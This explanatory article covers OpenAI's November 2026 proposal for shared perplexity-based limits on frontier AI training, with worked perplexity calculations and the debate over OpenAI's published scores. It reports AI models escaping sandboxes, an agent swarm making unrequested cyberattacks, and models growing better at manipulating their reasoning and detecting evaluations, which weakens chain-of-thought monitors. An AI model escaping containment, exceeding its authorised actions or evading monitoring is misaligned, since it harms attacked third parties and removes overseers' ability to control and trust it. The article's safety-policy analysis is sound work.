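# The design of the shared perplexity limits proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist in November 2026

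## What Pachocki proposed

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it he asked the leading AI companies to agree on "common limits", levels of development that none of them would pass until people can better understand and monitor what AI systems do. The limits would be based on perplexity, a score for how well an AI model predicts text, and on other measurements. With the essay, OpenAI released perplexity scores for its own models for the first time. Pachocki conceded that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

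### How a lab makes a model

The proposal concerns frontier developers, or labs, which are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These models read and write text in tokens, which are word fragments or other short pieces. Labs make the models in two stages, pretraining and post-training.

Ryan Greene describes pretraining in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026). The lab starts with a network whose internal settings, or weights, are random. It feeds in a sequence of tokens from a very large body of data, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, then adjusts the weights to make the real text slightly more likely. After a great many adjustments, the model has learned regularities that also help it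 predict text it has never seen. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the model's average surprise per token. Perplexity is the same quantity on an exponential scale, and a lower value of either means better prediction. This stage produces a base model.

Post-training is everything the lab does to the base model after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Labs teach reasoning, coding and conduct this way. For conduct, the grader is usually another AI that judges whether the model's actions fit a written specification, as Pachocki explained in an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). He thinks the many techniques labs use mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so he wants to track labs by their base models.

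Reinforcement learning also produced the "reasoning models" that labs now sell. Older chat models worked through a problem in writing only if a user told them to think step by step. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a reasoning model learns in training to write out its intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Labs can inspect this text with a chain-of-thought monitor, a system that reads it for signs of misconduct.

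The monitor depends on a rule about training. OpenAI rewards the outcome of the reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its written thoughts. Pachocki reported in September that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, and he gave three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and tool use, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. Second, they have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

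### The run-up

"Pacing" means deliberately slowing or staging frontier development so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI had some experience of this before the autumn. On 18 August 2026, Alex Heath reported in TIME (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

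Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, is an argument about collective action. He expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He wrote that OpenAI steers its research that way because it sees no other means of staying at the frontier, but he did not think researchers should collectively choose to greatly accelerate the field. He thought the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly was to secure critical computer systems against other people's AI, but that this did not excuse recklessness. In his view, no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are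 established".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, followed within a week with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay is dated only by month, but Louis Puel had published a full French text, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), in the journal Le Grand Continent by 12 September. Amodei had seen little sense in calls for a pause in 2023, because people could learn little from the weak models of the time about how a dangerous one would behave. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

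Amodei said that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it, but he was explicit that this pacing does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company with employee-level access, coordination among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and Amodei warned that some forms of such coordination are legally difficult and need government support. These limits are the closest proposal to Pachocki's, but they would let every lab continue more slowly, whereas his would cap the level labs can reach until the milestone is met.

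Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded warmly to Amodei. Tasneem Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing does not mean an end to innovation. But Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that the man calling for a slower race was winning it. Any limit that a leading lab designs can raise the same suspicion.

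OpenAI says that it stopped again in September, pausing both the training and the testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The company now cites that disadvantage as a reason for common rules, arguing that a lab that slows down alone falls behind the labs that do not. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation based on five principles, which include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

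### The proposal in its parts

Pachocki's November essay discusses shared safety measures and links there to Amodei's first essay. The proposal is one paragraph long, and David Manheim reproduced it the same day on the forum LessWrong in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026).

Pachocki begins by forecasting "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's newest models have not yet reached that range; they score just under 0.8, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's report *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). He does not know what the capabilities will be, and says labs may not be testing for them today. Over the same range, he expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them. This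 awareness makes tests less reliable, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well just while it lasts.

He then asks labs to work out shared norms for evaluating models of this strength. He also wants safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Critics should have red-teamed these arguments, or attacked them in search of flaws, by the time the model is "first used". Read literally, that includes a lab's use of the model for its own research, which can begin long before the lab sells access, though Pachocki does not say so explicitly. He wants shared transparency standards as well, and describes the release of OpenAI's own scores as a first step toward openness about pretraining.

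These norms would not stop a lab from training a stronger model, and Pachocki proposes only that developers "jointly endeavour" to establish them. The common limits are stricter, because developers would commit not to cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets both a first limit, on a measure that can be compared between labs, and the specific achievement that would allow labs to pass it. Further limits would follow in succession.

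Since log-perplexity falls as models improve, a limit on it would work as a floor. A lab could improve its base models until their log-perplexity fell to the agreed figure, and would then have to hold there. The limit would stay in place until researchers met the milestone, so it could be permanent. If they met it early, the limit would not hold the labs back. A pause of fixed length, by contrast, ends on schedule regardless of what researchers have learned.

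Pachocki's one example of a milestone is "the development of a successor to CoT monitors", where CoT stands for chain of thought. In September he had named better pretraining as one cause of the decline in monitoring, since it lets models do more without writing anything down. Perplexity tracks progress in pretraining, so a limit on it would restrain one cause of that decline until better monitors exist. Pachocki does not make the connection in these words, but it explains why he would pair this metric with this milestone.

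### What he leaves blank

- The number. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should sit. The window of 0.68 to 0.7 is his forecast of where new capabilities will appear. A limit meant to hold labs back from those capabilities would have to lie above 0.7, but that is an inference, and he does not make it.
- The start date. He gives none, so a lab that accepted the whole idea would still have no day from which to hold back.
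- The test for the milestone. "A successor to CoT monitors" names a type of tool. It sets no standard for how much misconduct the tool must catch or on which models someone must try it, and a lab eager to move on could present almost any new monitor as the successor.
- The parties. He writes of "developers" and "frontier model developers" without listing them. Nor does he say whether the limit would bind the others if one large lab refused to join, or what would happen if a Chinese lab passed it.
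- The checker. In *An Alien Mind* Pachocki had suggested that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety bars. When he sets out the common limits he gives the job to none of them, and he attaches no penalty to a breach.

OpenAI employees quickly presented this openness as intended. Manheim had objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so a naive comparison of per-token scores would place Anthropic closer to any fixed limit. By Manheim's account, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, all of OpenAI, replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Manheim argued that a company seeking a common rule in good faith does not leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting before it is fair. Pachocki's text supports the three employees, since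 it asks for a standard and does not claim to provide one. But if OpenAI has offered no specific rule, its rivals have nothing yet to accept or refuse.

### Endorsement by OpenAI's leadership

Altman backed the essay in a post on the day it appeared, calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and saying he hoped the field could agree on common limits. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the post in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Altman added that discussing perplexity could further the aims of the White House Accord, under which labs had already agreed to set safety standards. He had earlier told an audience at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. His support for common limits is compatible with that position only if a lab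 would also hold back without an agreement, which OpenAI says it did in September.

Eight days later OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy, at least in outline. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future* under their own names and the company's. They believe AI should give people more power over their lives and leave them in control of the future, and they treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They also grant that competition between companies drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, and any shared limit would have to withstand both pressures.

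The statement rests on two principles, which Stephen Downes quotes in a commentary of the same title (2026). The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a lab must show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing a capability threshold. The Next Web reports that the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman support using perplexity as the measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is close to Pachocki's example of a milestone. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen if a lab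 did not.

Downes dismissed the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of December 2026, because a limit without a number forbids nothing. But it overlooks the second principle, which would shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a lab should stop, to the lab that wants to go further. The first principle, from Altman and Brockman, would tie the limit to the distance between the model and people. A perplexity score does not by itself measure that distance, because it ranks models against one another. Pachocki's version avoids this problem by tying the limit to a figure for the model and to progress in monitoring.

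## Perplexity and the scores OpenAI published

OpenAI's scale runs from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to about 0.68 for the capabilities Pachocki expects next. A limit on that scale would be set in hundredths. Whether a hundredth is a large difference depends on how the score works and how fast it has been falling.

### Calculating the score

To score a base model, a lab takes a text that was not in the training data and goes through it one token at a time. At each position the lab looks up *p*, the probability the model gave to the token that does come next, and takes −ln *p*, the negative of its natural logarithm. That number is the surprise at that position. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on the right token, 0.69 when it gives the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 at one in a hundred. Averaging over the whole text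 gives the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Perplexity is e^(log-perplexity).

For example, a model is given "The" and has to predict the rest of the sentence "The train was late again." If each word and the full stop are one token each, it has five tokens to predict. The probabilities here are invented.

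| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Surprise (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| train | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| was | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| late | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| again | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The surprises add up to 8.05, so the log-perplexity is 8.05 / 5 = 1.61, and the perplexity is e^1.61, or 5. The model did as well on this sentence as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer. Their product is 0.00032, which is 0.2 to the fifth power, so the model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) was 0.2, and the perplexity is 1 / 0.2 = 5.

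Because the score averages logarithms, a bad miss raises perplexity far more than a good guess lowers it. If the model had given "again" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity of the sentence would have risen from 5 to about 12.6. Doubling the probability of "late" would have lowered it only to 4.35.

To convert OpenAI's scores into perplexities, we need to know which logarithm the company used. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the published chart as showing averages of natural logarithms. Training loss is usually calculated with natural logarithms, and Pachocki treats perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, the technical name for the average just described. If Raschka is right, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.69, and GPT-4's 0.91 is about 2.48. A score of 0.76, the best for which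 Pachocki has described results, would be 2.14, and 0.70 would be 2.01. If the company used logarithms to base 2, a score of 0.99 would be a perplexity of 1.99, but the models would rank in the same order.

These perplexities are low because the test text is computer code, where much of what comes next follows from the syntax or repeats an earlier name. GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.76 gives it about 47%. The typical probability reaches 50% at 0.693, inside Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.7. This is probably a coincidence, because splitting the same code into longer or shorter tokens would change the perplexity, and there is no mathematical reason for a model to behave differently once the probability passes 50%.

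Small differences in the average add up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens of code, lowering the average from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 150 units of surprise, so the better model gives the whole passage a probability about 10^65 times higher. Most of that gain could come from small improvements at many positions or from large ones at a few difficult positions, and the average doesn't show which.

### Why no model can reach zero

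In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model can compress the information in text. Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text, using few bits for tokens to which the model assigned high probability and many for those to which it assigned low probability. The length of the compressed file almost exactly equals the model's total loss on the text, converted from natural logarithms to bits. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and 0.76 to about 1.10, so the better model would compress the same code into a file roughly a quarter smaller.

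Compression has a limit, which Claude Shannon established in 1948. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) gives the result in its modern form: the best possible lossless encoder needs, on average, a number of bits equal to the entropy of the source. Entropy is the average surprise that would remain for a predictor that knew the true probability of every continuation. Any actual model does worse, and its expected score splits into two parts:

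log-perplexity = entropy of the text + penalty for wrong probabilities

The penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. Better pretraining can shrink it toward zero, but training can't change the entropy, because that part of the surprise comes from the text.

The entropy would be zero only if every token followed with certainty from the ones before it. Some tokens in a program nearly do, but nobody can work out from the earlier lines what a programmer will name a new function, how they will word a comment, or which of two equally good libraries they will import. A model could still score close to zero on a particular file by memorizing it, so a lab has to test on held-out data, and any leak of the test text into the training data would ruin the measurement.

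*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Gérald Aubard, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself calls the lowest possible score on OpenAI's test data unknown. Without that minimum, which is the entropy of the test code, we can't tell how close models are to the best possible score. Two hypothetical values show the difference this makes. If the minimum were 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have closed about 37% of the gap between GPT-4's score and the minimum. If it were 0.65, the same fall would have closed 58%, and a model at 0.70 would be within 0.05 of the minimum. Equal drops in score therefore need not be equal progress toward the best possible score, and a limit at 0.70 might stop pretraining well short of it or quite near it.

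### OpenAI's test set and its models

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onward, it has measured perplexity on a held-out sample of its own internal code. Pachocki calls this sample the "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests OpenAI used other test texts earlier.

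Private code suits the purpose well because copies are unlikely to appear in the public text that labs train on. An unsigned set of study notes, *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, records that OpenAI considers its internal codebase its best test of a model. The test set is also fixed, so OpenAI can test a model from 2022 and one from 2026 on the same text. However, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

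OpenAI published the scores of 13 models. The scores are for the base models, even where the chart uses the name of a finished product, and letting a model reason in writing before it answers does not lower them. The table below lists the models for which Pachocki or his readers have given a figure or a position. The figures for GPT-4o and o1 are Kaplan's, as reported in The Rupture Brief. On Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the relative positions off the chart.

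| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | similar to GPT-5.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | little changed from GPT-4 | – |
| GPT-5.3 | early 2026 | start of the new improvement | – |
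| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | similar to GPT-4.5 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | far below GPT-5.2 | – |
| Internal model | unreleased | clearly below GPT-6.2 Astra | – |

Pachocki credits the model he places at about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics, but he does not name it. The LessWrong user gw guesses from the chart's labels that the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining run (*gw's Shortform*, 2026).

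The scores changed surprisingly little in the middle of the series. The base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predicted the test code about equally well, although the two are almost three years apart and OpenAI's products improved enormously in between. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. His one exception is GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. The identical scores of GPT-4o and o1 fit this account and suggest that some of the 13 models share a base. If so, the series contains fewer than 13 independent pretraining results.

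### The bend in early 2026

After the flat stretch, progress accelerated steeply in 2026, as Pachocki's essay itself points out, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). Two days after the essay appeared, METR, a research organization that evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, measured the acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post written with Tom Cunningham, plots each score against the model's release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, OpenAI would need five months to make the progress that would have taken three years at the old pace.

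The steep line depends on a few models that OpenAI released within about nine months. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased internal model, the lowest point in the series, out of the calculation and marked it separately on their graph.

The sevenfold acceleration is less certain than the bend, because it is a ratio with a very small denominator, and small changes in that number shift it a lot. If the first line fell by 0.030 a year instead of 0.022, the acceleration would be about fivefold, and at 0.016 it would be nearly tenfold. METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

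A straight line also fits the early years rather badly. GPT-4 scored 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5, close to four years of progress at 0.022 a year, although OpenAI released the two models only months apart. The scores then barely moved until 2026. The history looks more like two large steps, one at GPT-4 and another in 2026, than steady progress. Someone who reads it that way will be slower to project the latest change forward than someone who sees two trends.

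Release dates add some uncertainty. A lab may finish pretraining a model many months before releasing it, and the delay differs between models. If OpenAI held back one base model for half a year and released the next one quickly, their points on the graph would be closer together in time than the research behind them was.

### Whether the measurement produced the bend

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. He objected more specifically that OpenAI scores its models on code, which labs have emphasized more in training their recent models. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it has become no better at predicting history books or medical notes, so its score would overstate general progress.

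The mechanism is real. Raschka mentions decisions about how much code to put into the training data as an example of the unglamorous work that produces pretraining gains. Researchers have also long known that a single average can hide a lot of variation. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers commonly report perplexity on one body of held-out text, although any such body mixes different kinds of language. It introduces a benchmark that measures how well a model fits 546 separate domains of English and code. OpenAI's published figure covers only one company's code.

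There is some evidence against Ord's objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of models whose weights anyone can download, Vladimir Ivanov found that it mattered little whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a miscellaneous mixture. His result is reassuring about code in general but less so about OpenAI's test, because he averaged several datasets in each category, and scores on individual datasets did not always agree as closely.

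The objection also does not easily explain the timing. A gradual increase in the share of code would tilt the whole curve downward. For the curve to bend in February 2026, OpenAI would have had to change its training mix suddenly around then, or add a large new supply of code. It may have done so, and it could settle the question by publishing the same 13 scores on ordinary prose. If the bend appeared there too, a change in the share of code could not explain much of it.

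Another possible weakness is the size of the test set, since OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data. If the surprise at individual tokens typically varies by about 2 units around its average, a test of 10,000 tokens would give a score with a margin of error of about 0.02, as large as a year of progress on METR's first line. With a million tokens the margin would shrink to 0.002. These figures treat the tokens as independent, which they are not, so the true margins would be wider. But OpenAI scores all the models on the same test, so unusually difficult code in the sample raises every score, and most of the error cancels when one model is compared with another. Random error could plausibly blur the small differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it is a poor explanation for a fall of more than a tenth of a unit across several successive models. The more serious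 danger is that a small sample represents one narrow style of programming, which would strengthen Ord's point about code.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer tokens leaves more to predict in each one, so the score per token rises even if the model has not changed. Suppose the new tokenizer split a passage into 950 tokens instead of 1,000. GPT-4, at 0.91 per token, would have a total surprise of 910, and GPT-4o, at 0.904, would have 859. The real improvement would be nearly 6%, while the chart shows less than 1%. An uncorrected switch would therefore make the early line too flat and METR's multiple too large. It would not explain why the scores dropped in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again that year.

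Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact, though he allows that it could be. The best independent check so far is the loss curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic's models on 4 December. Anthropic uses its own test data, so a quirk of OpenAI's codebase could not affect the curve. Techkoll reports that METR examined it and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. That makes it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a fault in one company's test, but it also suggests that much of the bend in OpenAI's curve is particular to OpenAI.

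### What could explain a real acceleration

Mowshowitz sees the scores as further evidence that AI progress is speeding up and will probably continue to. Pachocki seems to agree. He thinks the field could see a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027, which implies that he attributes the 2026 fall to research breakthroughs and thinks it could happen again.

gw thinks a duller explanation should be the default. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers went on finding improvements that no large model yet used. Then it fixed the problem. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and that date falls almost exactly on METR's breakpoint. OpenAI also had far more computing power available by then than its earlier base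 models had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger training runs in quick succession. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves room for a training run of the three to four months that outsiders estimate for the largest models. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but faults METR for leaving it out of its report.

The comparison with Anthropic gives this explanation some support. METR suggests that part of the difference between the two companies' curves may come from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. One would expect this if OpenAI had a backlog to clear and Anthropic did not. But a backlog at OpenAI does not explain why the fall in Anthropic's loss also sped up slightly, so a cause common to both companies, such as the growing use of AI in AI research, may also have contributed.

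The bend is also puzzling because it does not show up in measures of what finished models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index each combine many benchmark results into one score, and neither breaks from its trend in early 2026. If better prediction makes models more capable, a sudden improvement in prediction ought to show in these scores. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, while perplexity depends only on the first. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. If the company mainly improved the use of long reasoning until 2025 and mainly improved prediction afterward, the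 combined score could rise steadily while log-perplexity stayed flat and then fell sharply.

The note offers a hypothesis, and METR says such notes get less review than its reports. The hypothesis is reasonable because it would explain both the flat years and the bend. If it is correct, neither half of OpenAI's curve alone is a good guide to how quickly its products improved.

In its November post, METR asks for more data to help interpret the acceleration. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute, the amount of calculation that went into each model, in place of dates. That would help a great deal in separating the explanations. If the 2026 models lay on the same line as their predecessors, OpenAI would simply have started using more compute. If they lay well below it, the company would have found better methods, although the chart could not show whether those methods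 took two months or two years to discover.

The answer affects how soon a common limit would start to bind. At the rate of METR's steeper line, OpenAI's score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, while at the 2022 to 2025 rate it would take almost three years. If the recent plunge was mostly catching up, the average decline since GPT-4, a little over 0.04 a year, may be the better guide. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half.

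## The argument that better prediction brings greater capability

Pachocki argues that a lower score brings abilities that people have reason to worry about. The date on which OpenAI reaches 0.70 matters only if he is right. He thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in pretraining, so perplexity could give the field "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Such a benchmark is useful only if models with the same score can do roughly the same things, however their developers reached it. He also says that nobody knows which capabilities a lower score will bring, so labs that test only for dangers they have already named may miss new ones. He thinks AI may soon speed up pretraining research, and he wants a measure that works however much of the research AI does.

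### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The equivalence is a mathematical result, and arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. In the earlier example, a model that has read "The" gives the five tokens of "train was late again." probabilities of 0.05, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.80.

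The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. It keeps the share for "train", which is 0.05 wide, and divides that among the tokens that could follow. The share for "was" is 40% of it, or 0.02. By the full stop the interval is 0.00032 wide. Any number inside it identifies the whole sentence, and one can be written in 13 binary digits. As ordinary text, at eight bits per character, the same words take 176 bits. A decoder that runs the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the sentence exactly. Better predictions would make the final interval wider, so a shorter number could identify the sentence.

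We can also turn a compressor into a predictor. If a compressor shortens a text to L bits, we can treat it as a model that gives the text a probability of 2^−L. To predict the next word, we try each candidate and see how many bits it adds to the compressed file. A word that adds three bits counts as half as likely as a word that adds two.

Better prediction lets a model compress text into smaller files, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can find a security flaw or prove a theorem. There is reason to expect a connection, because a lot of text records the result of someone's thinking. For example, a program might define a function and then check whether it returns the right value for the input 12. A model that knows only the programming language's grammar can tell that a number comes next, but it has to spread its probability over many numbers. A model that can work through the function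 can put nearly all its probability on the right one.

Models learn spelling, syntax and common phrases early in training, so as the score falls, more of the remaining improvement should come from tokens that take some understanding to predict. If so, a drop of a few hundredths late in the series could bring a larger change in ability than the same drop at the start. This is plausible as a description of the average, but only experiments can show whether it is true.

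### The capabilities matched to OpenAI's scores

Pachocki's main evidence is the history of OpenAI's own models. Stanciuc summarizes it as a series of drops in the score, each bringing new skills, beginning with fluent conversation. Abu-Fadel (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that GPT-4's score coincided with productive chain-of-thought reasoning, which helped lead to today's reasoning models. Pachocki reports the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics" at scores below 0.8.

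| Log-perplexity | Model | Capability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful chains of thought |
| below 0.8 | newer models | expert-level cybersecurity, advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | unnamed | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | none yet | "further transformative capabilities", kind unknown |

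The most striking results are in mathematics. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42% of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics.

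Only the timing connects this release to the unnamed model at 0.76, but two details make better prediction a reasonable explanation for the results. First, each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which, as Leech and colleagues point out, rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents OpenAI had used before. A huge amount of computation per problem therefore can't explain the results. Second, Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it concentrated on that, but that it had other priorities. This suggests that the model wasn't built specially for mathematics. Results from a specialized model would be much weaker evidence for the benefits of general pretraining.

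The history is still weak evidence that better prediction causes greater capability. Pachocki matched the capabilities to the scores after the fact, using one company's models. Almost everything about those models has changed since 2022, including the amount of computing power and the length of reinforcement learning, so any ability that appeared late will line up with a low score. The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is also a problem for his argument, because OpenAI's products kept improving throughout it. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes that gain largely to reinforcement learning.

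Pachocki answers that post-training harnesses intelligence that pretraining has already produced. His September essay gives the example of RLSlow, a project that in mid-2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4, produced the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He describes this training as unlocking the ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. On his account, a base model at 0.91 was already capable enough for reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model.

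A good test would give base models with different perplexity scores the same reinforcement learning and compare the results. If the weaker models gained almost as much, pretraining would account for less of the improvement. For now, the more direct evidence concerns what models can do without written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that lower base-model perplexity improves reasoning of this kind. The LessWrong user draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence for the same link and describes the correlation as strong. These results fit Pachocki's account well, because a model that doesn't write out its reasoning can't make up for poor prediction by thinking longer.

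### Whether equal scores mean equal abilities

Researchers were studying the relationship between loss and ability well before OpenAI published its scores. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) examined Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights, at many points during training. At a given perplexity, models of different sizes had learned to predict much the same tokens. Perplexity also predicted how well models of any size did on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Xia and colleagues concluded that perplexity was a better guide to a model's behavior than its size or the computation used to train it.

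Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 300 million to 32 billion weights with the same data, tokenizer and architecture, and tested them on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less did about equally well if their losses were equal. This is close to the evidence Pachocki needs, but these models shared a training recipe, while his proposal covers rival labs with different data, tokenizers and architectures.

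*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, is the main study for comparing models from different developers. They measured how well about 30 public models compressed text, using bits per character so that different tokenizers would not distort the comparison, and compared the results with average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area. However, they chose text to suit each ability, using web pages for knowledge, code for coding and mathematical papers for mathematics. OpenAI uses a sample of code to represent all abilities, and the study doesn't show that this would work equally well.

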